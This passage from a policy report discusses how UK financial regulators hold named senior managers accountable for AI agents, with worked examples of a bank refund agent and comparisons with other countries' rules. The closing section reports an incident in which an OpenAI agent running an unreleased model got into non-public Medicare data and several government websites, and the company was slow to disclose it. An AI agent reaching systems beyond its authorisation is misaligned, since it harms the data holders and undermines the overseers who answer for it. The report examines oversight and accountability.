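Francis, in *Gone to Pottage*, called the result a serious blow to the FSA's attempts to hold senior figures at large firms responsible for compliance breaches, and thought it an odd case for the regulator to pursue. The FSA accepted the decision but said it would keep pursuing senior managers.

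### How many executives have been penalised

Regulators have imposed few penalties under the SMCR, and only some of them concerned oversight. The PRA's fine against Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, was only the third successful action by either regulator against a senior manager for breaking the Conduct Rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*. It was the second case about reasonable steps, after Abarca's.

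JD Supra reported that Hunter was fined £118,808, partly for not taking reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control. At various times he had also done some or all of the work of the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer, which presumably made it hard to argue that a colleague was responsible for a failure.

The remaining case was about an executive's own behaviour. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous whistleblowing letter. The FCA later decided to ban him from senior posts in finance over a letter that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and set a fine of about £1.1 million. Although Staley is by far the best-known executive penalised under the regime, neither of his cases required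 a regulator to decide how closely a chief executive should supervise a department. Abarca's case is therefore a better guide to what might happen to an executive if an AI agent fails.

Investigations are more common than penalties. In November 2024 the FCA had 23 open cases against senior managers for possible breaches of the regime. HSF Kramer (2024) pointed out that the FCA had 336 open investigations into individuals that March, so senior managers were a small part of its work. The FCA had opened 12 cases against senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in 2024.

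The FCA also gave the main issue in each of the 23 cases. It classed three as senior manager failings and three as problems with systems and controls, and these six are the most likely to be about oversight. Seven concerned honesty, integrity or reputation, three concerned misleading statements and two concerned fraud against consumers. The rest were a mixture. The division is rough, because a case filed under honesty may also involve poor supervision, but it suggests oversight was the main issue in about a quarter of the cases.

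The FCA closed 32 investigations into senior managers between January 2022 and November 2024, most of them without a penalty. In two, it had dropped the suspected breaches of the regime before closing the investigation. Of the other 30, 28 ended with no formal action and two with a fine or public censure. None led to a ban. These figures cover only the FCA's investigations, so they exclude the PRA's fines on Abarca and Hunter.

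The FCA has since become somewhat more active. It opened seven cases against senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them against chief executives, according to figures requested by the law firm Ashurst. More recent totals don't separate senior managers from other individuals. AML Intelligence reported that the FCA had 127 enforcement operations open at the end of March 2026, involving 218 individuals and 108 firms.

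Of the 23 enforcement operations the FCA opened between June and December 2025, six were solely about individuals, according to Mondaq. AML Intelligence also wrote that such cases made up fewer than 1% of new ones, but that figure seems to belong to a different kind of case. The FCA gives it for a category it calls "failure to meet standards", which covered around 2,600 firms in 2025/26.

### Why there are so few oversight cases

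In 2020, when the count was 34 investigations and one fine, the FCA pointed out that the regime was still new. It had covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions since 2016, but about 48,000 other firms had joined only in December 2019. That was a fair point then, but it explains much less now that those firms have been in the regime for more than six years.

The burden of proof is a more lasting explanation. Allen & Overy suggested that some of the early fear of the regime may have been left over from the abandoned plan to reverse it. The regulator still has to prove what a competent manager would have done, which the FSA failed to do against Pottage. The PRA had Abarca's signed statement as definite evidence, but an executive who never asked a question may leave much less.

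Investigations are also slow. City A.M. reported in *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* that the FCA had closed only 35 of the 68 investigations it had opened under the regime since 2017, and had issued two final notices. Evidence weakens during long investigations as people change jobs and forget meetings.

The FCA now prefers to deal with many problems through supervision, for instance by getting a firm to fix its controls, and keeps full investigations for the most serious suspected harm, according to Linklaters. It has also closed about 100 investigations without action since 2023 to clear old cases, according to Mondaq. So the 28 senior managers who faced no formal action were not necessarily found to have behaved reasonably, and some of their cases may have been closed just to reduce the backlog.

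Bovill, a consultancy that obtained the early figures, was harsher and doubted that the regime had the right tools, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. It had expected more cases once the regime reached smaller firms, where it should be easier to see who made a decision, but few came. Bovill also rejected the idea that penalties were rare because executives had become more careful, since the FCA kept opening cases and then dropping them. That objection is reasonable but not conclusive, because the figures count only the executives whom the FCA suspected and can't show how many failures careful executives prevented.

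The number of penalties also understates the regime's effect on executives. The FCA may investigate someone for years before dropping the case, and Mondaq notes that this affects people's lives and often their livelihoods.

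## Who is accountable in a UK financial firm when an AI agent causes harm?

The cases against Abarca, Hunter and Staley did not involve AI agents, so they settle little about who would be accountable for one. The regulators' position has barely changed since 2022. They say a firm doesn't need a dedicated executive for AI, because whoever is responsible for an area of the business is also responsible for the AI in it. They have been much slower to explain how much that executive must know about an AI agent, and what she must do about it, for them to accept that she took reasonable steps.

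### No separate executive for AI

In the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), a joint discussion paper, the PRA and the FCA noted that the SMCR had no senior management function for AI. The closest existing functions were the chief operations function, which covers a firm's technology, and the chief risk function, which covers its risk controls. The regulators also reasoned that in firms that must have a senior manager for every business area, one of those managers is already responsible for any use of AI.

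That guarantees that somebody is accountable but doesn't settle who. A refund agent is a piece of technology, a risk to the bank and a way of serving customers, and the bank may have a different senior manager for each. The regulators knew firms were unsure how to split the responsibility and suggested two remedies. One was to add AI to the list of prescribed responsibilities. The other was to create a certified role for staff who develop or deploy AI systems, similar to the one that already existed for algorithmic trading.

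The regulators received 54 responses, which they summarised a year later in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023). Most respondents opposed a new prescribed responsibility for AI. Several argued that a firm has too many uses of AI for one executive, or that existing responsibilities already covered them. Many wanted the people running each business area to remain accountable for its AI. Two warned that the new responsibility would probably fall to the chief operations officer and overburden her. But some thought it would give firms an incentive to take accountability for AI seriously, and two liked the idea of regulators having a single contact.

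Banks and industry bodies, which made up more than 40% of the respondents, had an obvious interest in sparing their executives a new duty, but their argument for local ownership is a good one. An executive for AI at the imaginary bank could approve the refund agent, but the head of customer operations decides how many reviewers the refunds department employs and what the refund rules are. If the bank had such an executive, the head of customer operations might also see the agent's mistakes as somebody else's responsibility. Some respondents suggested a central committee to approve AI projects, and the regulators noted that a firm could have one and still keep business areas accountable.

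FS2/23 contained no policy decision, but the regulators have since kept the existing arrangement. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they told a parliamentary inquiry that firms did not need a dedicated senior management function for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects the focus in many firms to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally looks after technology. This differs somewhat from the local owners the respondents asked for. The executive who runs refunds and the executive who runs technology could each expect the other to answer for the refund agent, unless they have clearly agreed who will.

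### What the Treasury Committee asked for

Respondents in 2022 were keener on guidance, and most wanted the regulators to explain what reasonable steps mean for AI, provided that the explanation was practical. A few worried that it would duplicate or confuse what already existed. The regulators had acknowledged that their guidance on reasonable steps did not mention autonomous technology, and that such technology was less widespread when they wrote it.

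The FCA and the PRA each published an update on AI. According to DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus*, both considered that the SMCR already ensured accountability for the safe use of AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, was not satisfied. It opened an inquiry in February 2025 and published its conclusions in its *15th Report* on 20 January 2026.

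Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that MPs on the Treasury Committee thought regulators were doing too little to prevent harm from AI and urged them to drop their "wait and see" approach. The MPs wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026, including on how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, they recommended that the guidance be comprehensive and practical, and that it cover both senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI and "the level of assurance expected" from them.

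Assurance here means evidence that a system works and remains under control, and the level of assurance is how much of that evidence an executive needs before she relies on the system. The head of customer operations might reasonably want to know whether she can accept the supplier's test results for the refund agent, or must have her own staff repeat the tests or pay an outside expert to do so. At TSB, Abarca accepted too little evidence from a supplier, but his case does not show how much would have been enough.

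According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the regulators pointed to the FCA's 2024 AI update in replies published in April. That update explained how the SMCR and other existing rules apply to AI. The FCA had also promised in March to publish examples of good and poor practice.

### The Mills Review's five levels

Before those examples appeared, Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director of the FCA, gave its board a longer analysis it had requested on the future of AI in retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and found that firms wanted to know how to apply the existing rules to AI, and that none of them argued for changing the accountability model.

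Mills sorts uses of AI into five levels according to what the human still has to do. He assesses how well the Senior Managers Regime, the part of the SMCR that covers executives, still works at each level. The table adds what each level might look like in the bank's refunds department.

| Level | Human's role | In the refunds department | Mills's finding for the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee has AI summarise a complaint and does the rest herself | Effective, because a human directly oversees each task |
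| 2 | Collaborator | An employee and the AI work out the refund together | Effective |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI recommends an amount and an employee decides | Effective, but staff may need to challenge the AI's output |
| 4 | Approver | The AI prepares the payment and an employee authorises it | More complex, because overseeing the process is harder |
| 5 | Observer | The AI pays refunds within set limits and employees monitor the results | A pressure point, because meaningful human control is hard to prove |

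Even at level 5, an executive's Statement of Responsibilities still covers refunds, and Mills does not find that accountability disappears at any level. But the executive may struggle to control the agent, and to prove later that she did. Models can be opaque, and their performance can drift as products and customers change. A firm may also depend on a supplier whose model it cannot inspect. Mills warns that a regulator might then be unable to identify who was responsible in practice, or that the responsible person might have had no meaningful control. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an automated system causes harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. Whether it would be fair to penalise an executive in that position is a separate question.

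Better technology might narrow the gap. Mills mentions future models that are less opaque, and testing tools that would help executives check a system before and after launch. He also thinks clearer guidance on reasonable steps would make firms more confident about using autonomous AI.

The levels depend on where human approval sits, which is a weakness because approval can be a poor safeguard. The refund agent is classed as level 4 because a reviewer authorises every payment. But the reviewer has only 63 seconds per refund, so in practice the agent is close to level 5, without the limits and monitoring that a bank would presumably want if it knew the agent was acting alone. Mills recognises that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or trust the model too readily. An executive who relied on the level 4 label could easily miss that this had happened.

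Suppose the head of customer operations sends only the 120 largest refunds to reviewers and lets the agent pay the other 1,080 within strict limits. Nine-tenths of refunds would move to the level at which Mills thinks the regime is under most strain. Yet the head of customer operations might have more control than before, because reviewers would have time to read the largest refunds and she could assign other staff to monitor the rest.

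### How many firms use agents

Most firms do not yet seem to give agents that much freedom. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the increase is uncertain because the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 84 (80%) had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

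That description best fits Mills's first three levels, where he considers the regime effective. The 80% applies only to firms that completed the full survey, and those with a lot of AI may have been more willing to complete it, so the figure doesn't show that four in five British financial firms use agents. The survey does suggest that deploying an agent is still quite different from letting it act alone in this industry. Mills expects the difference to shrink, and thinks many firms could give AI considerably more autonomy by 2030.

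### What the FCA published

The FCA published its promised examples on 19 October 2026 in *AI in financial services* (2026). It has 20 short case studies and applies whether a firm built its AI tool, bought it or acquired it as part of another system, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA calls the examples illustrative and expects them to change as practice develops.

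The FCA commends firms whose senior managers take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas and seek expert help when they need it. It also wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. As poor practice, it describes firms that launched AI tools before deciding how to govern them, so staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision when risks emerged. Adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their records.

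In a speech on the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that senior managers are personally accountable for AI systems and that many firms still invest too little in governance, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Legal 500 reported that she also confirmed the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses.

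The Committee therefore got a publication about ten weeks before its deadline, but only part of what it had asked for. The law firm Lewis Silkin writes in *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) that the FCA holds firms responsible for what their AI does, and that they cannot pass that responsibility to a supplier or a model. The FCA will also expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

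The FCA offers much less guidance on how much assurance executives need. Its advice to take reasonable steps to understand the risks is nearly circular, because executives wanted to know which steps are reasonable. The publication creates no new expectations, and examples of what other firms did cannot establish whether the head of customer operations should test the agent on 500 past refunds or 50,000.

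The FCA has some good reasons for stopping there. The right amount of testing depends on what an agent is allowed to do, and a figure that suits £5 refunds would be far too low for mortgages. Detailed guidance could also be out of date within months. Some of the industry had asked for roughly this kind of help. TheCityUK, a trade body, said in its submission to Mills, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, that some members favoured illustrative, non-binding examples, while others wanted any clarification to address clearly defined problems for which there was evidence.

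Non-binding examples may still matter in a future case. The FCA considers what a senior manager should have known, and an executive who now launches an agent without deciding who may stop it would struggle to argue that she had not been warned. But the Committee had asked for comprehensive guidance, and in July Mills was still recommending that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. The Paypers reports that the FCA is working on six of his seven recommendations, with more emphasis on testing and monitoring than on further consultation. Executives may therefore learn what the FCA expects mainly from its supervisors.

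### Who would own the refund agent?

Suppose the bank rents its refund agent from an AI company. At least three senior managers could arguably be responsible for the agent. The head of customer operations runs the refunds department. The chief operations officer runs the bank's technology, and the chief risk officer oversees its risk controls.

The head of customer operations is the best choice for accountable owner, since she controls most of what determines whether customers get the right refund. AI has no prescribed responsibility, so her Statement of Responsibilities would not necessarily have to mention the agent. An entry that reads "customer operations, including refunds" would probably cover it. More detailed statements would make it much easier to see who had to do what:

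- The head of customer operations is responsible for all refund decisions, including those that an AI agent makes or proposes. She sets the agent's payment limits, decides how many reviewers there are and can suspend the agent.
- The chief operations officer is responsible for the agent's access to the bank's systems, the contract with its supplier and the testing of technical changes.
- The chief risk officer is responsible for independent checks on the agent and for telling the board if its error rate exceeds an agreed limit.

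Even these statements leave a gap. If the supplier replaces the agent's underlying model, the chief operations officer is responsible for the technical change. But the new model may also change how much customers are paid, which is the responsibility of the head of customer operations. Each could assume the other had approved the new model. The bank could prevent this by requiring the chief operations officer to tell the head of customer operations about any new model and get her approval before it goes live. DP5/22 cites similar advice from IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, which recommends that someone suitably senior sign off both the first deployment of an AI system and any substantial update.

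A small lender might have none of these three executives. Most smaller firms are exempt from the chief operations and chief risk functions and from the rule that every area must have a senior manager. Responsibility for an agent there would probably fall to the chief executive, who may know less about refunds than the head of customer operations but would have fewer colleagues to shift the blame to.

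### The steps she would need to show

DP5/22 suggests thinking about reasonable steps at each stage of an AI system's life, starting before launch, but the regulators have no checklist for a refund agent.

The head of customer operations should first decide what the agent may do. She could let it pay up to £50 without approval, cap its total daily payments and prevent it from changing a customer's bank details. If it proposed paying £4,000 instead of £40, a reviewer would have to approve the payment. Mills expects financial firms to automate routine, easily reversible tasks first and to put stronger controls on actions that involve a lot of money or matter greatly to a customer.

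She would then need evidence that the agent works, for instance from running it on old refunds for which the bank knows the correct amount. An overall score isn't enough. Suppose 60 of the day's 1,200 refunds concern the accounts of customers who have died, and the agent gets 20 of those wrong but only four of the other 1,140. It would still get 98% right overall, but a third of the bereaved families would receive the wrong amount. The FCA's examples of good practice include testing outcomes for different kinds of customer, which would reveal this.

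The regulators pointed out in 2022 that reviewers may simply accept what a system recommends, a tendency known as automation bias, and said that firms should check whether their human oversight works. The head of customer operations could measure how long reviewers take to approve refunds, and plant wrong refunds to see whether reviewers catch them, but she would then have to act on the results. If she read a report showing that reviewers miss most planted errors and changed nothing, that report would be damaging evidence against her.

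She also needs to be able to stop the agent, which is difficult in practice. Suppose that working out a refund by hand takes ten minutes. Without the agent, three reviewers could process 126 refunds a day, and more than 1,000 customers would join the queue every day. To make stopping the agent a practical option, she might train staff from other departments to help in an emergency, or keep an older system ready for simple refunds. One respondent to DP5/22 suggested measuring how easily a firm could turn off an AI system without disrupting its services. The FCA now expects firms to have fallback options.

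Finally, the bank has to know when the supplier changes the agent. Respondents to DP5/22 complained that suppliers do not always tell firms enough about AI products to govern them properly. The contract could require the supplier to give notice of a new model and allow the bank time to repeat its tests. If the supplier refused, the executives would have to consider whether the bank should let that agent make payments at all.

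Security is also part of this, because an attacker who took control of the agent could use it to pay themselves. In September 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms were handling the cyber risks of the most advanced AI models. According to TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), the review's findings covered governance, human oversight, third-party risk and firms' ability to validate AI systems, and they also apply to AI in customer services.

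The head of customer operations can delegate most of this work, as long as she supervises it and keeps enough records to show that she did.

### After 4,000 wrong refunds

One Monday, the supplier replaces the agent's model. The new version misreads one of the bank's refund rules, and 200 customers a day now get less than they are owed. One owed £40, for example, gets £25. The amounts look plausible and the reviewers have about a minute for each, so they approve them. It takes 20 working days for somebody to connect the rising complaints with the update, and by then 4,000 customers have been refunded too little.

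The bank should first stop the agent and pay customers what it owes them. In 2022 the regulators asked whether firms should have to reverse an AI system's decisions or compensate the people it harmed. Here the bank would almost certainly have to pay, since the customers are entitled to the money anyway. It would probably also have to report the failure to the FCA.

A regulator would have to prove that the bank broke a rule before it could penalise the head of customer operations under the duty of responsibility. The most obvious candidate is the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that require firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The bank might reply that it could not have foreseen this particular mistake. The FCA could answer that model changes often cause mistakes of some kind, and that the bank should have been checking for them.

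The regulator would then have to prove that she was responsible for refunds, which her Statement of Responsibilities should make easy, and that she did not take reasonable steps. The second point would depend largely on whether she had arranged any monitoring apart from the reviewers. Suppose an employee had picked 50 completed refunds at random every day and recalculated them from scratch. At ten minutes each, this would take a little over eight hours. The sample would have contained an average of one wrong refund a day when the agent was 98% accurate, and about eight after the update.

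If the bank had paused the agent whenever the sample contained five or more errors, it would have had a 94% chance of catching the problem on the first day and a false alarm about once every 300 working days. Around 200 customers would have been affected instead of 4,000. A regulator could plausibly argue that a competent senior manager would have arranged such an easy check, but it would have to show that this was reasonable to expect before the failure.

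If she had arranged the check, but the employee responsible had stopped doing it and invented the results, the same 4,000 customers would have been underpaid. But she may well have taken reasonable steps if she had chosen him carefully and supervised him properly.

Her position would be much worse if she had seen the complaints double in the second week and not asked why. The minutes and emails would show what she knew, much as Abarca's letter from SABIS did. The chief operations officer might be in more trouble than she is if the supplier had warned him about the new model and he had not passed the warning on. A regulator could also pursue both.

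The case is hardest to judge when there is no faulty update. At its usual 98% accuracy, the agent makes 24 mistakes a day and reaches 4,000 in 167 working days, or about eight months, without setting off an alarm. The regulator would presumably ask whether employees had made more mistakes before the bank introduced the agent, and whether the bank looked for wrong refunds and corrected them. An executive who had considered the error rate and budgeted for finding the mistakes would be in a better position than one who had never asked about it.

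Mills worries that senior managers will struggle to show they took reasonable steps when AI acts autonomously. The burden of proof is on the regulator, so missing records could also help an executive. But relying on this is risky, since a regulator could treat missing records as evidence of poor control.

Regulators have rarely penalised executives for poor oversight, so a fine is probably not the most likely outcome. The FCA might just make sure the bank repays its customers and improves its controls.

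### Reviewers remain part of the system

The FCA still expects meaningful human oversight when the bank has named an accountable executive, so the regime adds to the reviewers' work rather than replacing it. The bank has some freedom over where to put people. Mills mentions approval before an action, supervision while a process runs and review of exceptions. The imaginary bank could use all three, with reviewers approving the largest refunds, a supervisor watching the daily totals and specialists investigating anything unusual.

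The regulators have not defined how much time or information makes oversight meaningful, but in DP5/22 they cited the view of the UK's data protection regulator that a decision can still count as fully automated if a human merely rubber-stamps it. By that standard, the head of customer operations could not rely on the reviewers' signatures on the 4,000 wrong refunds as proof that people had been in control. An investigator would want to know how long the reviewers had for each refund, what their screens showed and who had decided that this was enough.

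## Where else must a named person answer for an AI system?

Outside UK finance, several governments want organisations to decide who is responsible for their AI, but few threaten that person with a penalty. The table compares five arrangements.

| Where it applies | Who is named | What they must do | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: organisations that use AI agents | No particular post; the organisation divides responsibility among its staff | Limit what agents can do and keep human checks effective | No penalty, because the framework is voluntary |
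| Australia: federal agencies | An accountable official for the agency and an owner for each use of AI that the policy covers | Carry out the policy; assess and monitor the particular use | The standard sets no penalty |
| United States: federal agencies | A chief AI officer | Promote AI, keep track of it and oversee how the agency manages its risks | No personal penalty |
| UK: online platforms | A senior manager, if the regulator asks for one | Take all reasonable steps to see that the company answers the regulator's questions | Criminal offence |
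| EU: organisations that use high-risk AI | The people who oversee the system | Oversee it in daily use | Fines fall on the organisation |

### Singapore's framework for agents

Only Singapore wrote its framework specifically for AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched it on 22 January 2026. It covers organisations that build their own agents and those that use somebody else's, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

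When Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI, the government emphasised that humans are ultimately accountable, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government left organisations to decide which people are accountable. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* explains that organisations should divide responsibilities among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to the user or agent that supervises it.

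Suppose an online shop in Singapore uses a refund agent similar to the imaginary bank's. If the shop followed the framework, it could trace a wrong refund to a particular agent and the user who supervised it. But the managers who approved the agent, the team that set it up and the team that secured it would each have only part of the responsibility, and no executive would necessarily answer for the whole. If the supervising user were a reviewer, the record would also identify her.

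The framework does deal with weak human approval. Organisations should audit whether their approvals work, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA's update of 20 May added best practices and case studies on several problems, including automation bias. An organisation that took this seriously would find that its reviewers approve almost everything. The decision to hire more reviewers would then be up to the organisation.

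### Australia's register of owners

Australia's government has more precise rules about naming the people responsible. The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers federal departments and many other agencies. It creates two roles, which the same agency's *Standard for accountability* describes in detail.

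An accountable official puts the policy into practice across an agency and notifies the Digital Transformation Agency of high-risk uses of AI. Each use the policy covers also has an accountable use-case owner, who must assess its likely effects, reassess them when necessary and monitor the use regularly.

The agency keeps a register of these uses. Each entry lists the owner's name and email address, what the AI does, and how risky it is before and after safeguards. Entries for high-risk uses also list the date of the next review. The agency sends its register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

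The Australian policy is more specific than the SMCR in one respect. A British bank can cover an AI refund agent with a general line about customer operations in an executive's Statement of Responsibilities. An Australian agency with a comparable agent, if the policy covered it, would have to list that agent and name the person accountable for it.

However, the named person may not have much power. Accountable officials should have enough authority and influence to get the policy carried out, but the standard does not require use-case owners to be senior or to control a budget. Agencies can divide an owner's accountability between business and technology staff, and an owner can delegate the work. The accountable official's role can also be split or shared.

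This flexibility is sensible because the person who understands a benefits system may not understand the model inside it, and two people could cover both. But the named owner could also be a project manager who has no authority to switch the agent off, too few reviewers and no money to hire more. She would then become the moral crumple zone, taking the blame a grade or two above the frontline reviewers, while the people who set the budget would still not be accountable.

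### American chief AI officers

In April 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, gave federal agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. His memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), required the largest agencies to appoint a senior executive or someone of equivalent rank. The officer keeps a list of the agency's AI uses and oversees compliance with the risk rules.

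The officer is also supposed to get the agency to use more AI. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes officers in the redefined role as "change agents and AI advocates". Somebody who wants AI to succeed may be good at fixing its problems, but the two duties can conflict. Similarly, before the Tempe crash, the head of operations at Uber's self-driving unit was also responsible for safety.

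One of the officer's powers does resemble the responsibility of a British senior manager. Agencies must take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, such as testing it before launch. The chief AI officer can waive a precaution for a particular system, but only after concluding in writing that complying would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power to a subordinate, and must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. If the system later caused harm, an investigator would know who had waived the precaution and why.

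Agencies are supposed to make most decisions about risk further down the hierarchy, and must enable accountable officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept the risks of a use of AI. This is nearly the opposite of the SMCR, which focuses on the most senior person responsible for an area. Vought did encourage agencies to choose officials who are accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. The head of a benefits programme may well understand an agent's mistakes better than a chief AI officer does. But the "lowest appropriate" standard is a concern because it could leave junior staff taking the blame.

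The definition of high-impact AI helps somewhat, because a system can qualify whether or not a human oversees its decisions. An agency therefore cannot avoid the precautions just by adding a reviewer who clicks "approve".

The memo sets no personal penalty for a chief AI officer who does the job badly. If a high-impact system does not meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it.

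### The named manager in the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act regulates search engines and services where users share content with each other. It comes closest to the SMCR in holding a named person accountable for a company's failure, though it uses criminal law and covers much less.

Ofcom, the regulator, can legally demand information from a company by sending it an information notice. Section 103 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since 10 January 2024, lets Ofcom require the company to name a senior manager in its reply. That manager must play a significant role in how the company complies with the Act, and must plausibly be able to make sure the company obeys the notice. The company must tell the manager she is being named, and the notice must explain what could happen to her.

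The named senior manager commits an offence if the company commits any of four offences and she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it: failing to comply with Ofcom's notice, giving false information, providing encrypted information that Ofcom cannot understand, or destroying or altering evidence. Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, she has a defence if she did not know the company had named her. For a failure to comply, she also has a defence if she became a senior manager too recently to have done anything about it.

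Suppose Ofcom asks a social media company how long its moderators spend on each post. The named manager has to make sure the company gives a complete and accurate answer. If the true answer is ten seconds and the company says so, she has met this duty. The rule does not make her responsible for giving moderators more time, though the answer may lead Ofcom to investigate the company.

Other parts of the Online Safety Act go further. If a company fails to follow an Ofcom order to meet a child-safety duty, an officer whose consent, connivance or neglect led to the failure could face up to two years in prison, according to RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* (2023). The officer would have some warning, because Ofcom must investigate, issue a provisional notice and consider the company's response before making a final decision.

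Ofcom has also recommended measures that look much like the SMCR's paperwork. Its *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* recommends that every service name an individual who answers to its most senior governing body for compliance with its illegal content duties. It also recommends that large services, and those with several kinds of risk, have written statements of responsibilities for the senior managers who make decisions about those risks. Ofcom issued the codes on 24 February 2025, according to its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026).

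The codes define accountability as having to explain and justify decisions to that governing body, presumably the board at most companies. A board that wanted growth more than careful moderation might be easy to satisfy. The FCA can judge a bank executive's conduct independently of her board.

### The EU starts with the overseer

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act focuses on the people who oversee an AI system rather than on senior managers. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The high-risk category includes some AI used in hiring, but an AI agent that handles refunds would probably fall outside it.

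Suppose the online shop has a branch in Paris and uses an agent to shortlist job applicants. The Act would require it to choose a competent recruiter to oversee the agent, but not to name an executive who answers for her oversight. The Act therefore relies on the recruiter, who is the person most likely to be blamed if the agent rejects good applicants.

It also obliges the shop to give her training, authority and support, and the shop would face any fine for failing to do so. If the shop allowed her 63 seconds per application, she could argue that it had never given her the support she needed, but it would be harder for her to find out who had set that limit.

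The EU has postponed its obligations for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. In *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, Noon (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause, since other rules already apply. In the UK, for example, people affected by automated decisions have had a new right to human review since February 2026. Companies will therefore need reviewers whether or not they name an executive.

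### What the companies that build frontier AI face

The developers of the most advanced AI systems have made public promises about oversight, but the rules written for these companies create little personal legal risk for their executives. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an executive who broke it might be embarrassed but could not be fined under it.

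California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither law has an equivalent of the UK's duty of responsibility. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents, and both impose civil penalties on companies that violate them.

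### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was running on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed personal health records or sensitive data.

OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. By then, 12 weeks had passed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that the company's agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

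None of the arrangements in the table would have made a named person answerable for this agent. Australia's accountable officials and use-case owners answer for AI that their own agencies use. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had not deployed the agent and did not know it was there.

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions in Sydney from a parliamentary committee on AI. OpenAI had chosen him to appear in place of Sam Altman, the chief executive, who had declined. No law had made Kwon responsible for the evaluation. The committee could question him in public, but it had no power like the FCA's to fine him for failing to oversee the agent. The government was separately considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

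Kwon apologised and said OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. The company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts better. Staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical staff to contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The explanation is believable, but it leaves unclear who was supposed to decide when to tell the government.

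A named-owner rule would have settled that in advance. Suppose the law had required OpenAI to name an executive responsible for testing its agents and for any harm they did outside the company. Investigators could have asked her what the agent was allowed to access, who was monitoring it and when she first heard about the breach. She would also have had a personal reason to notify the government in August, especially if the law had set a deadline.

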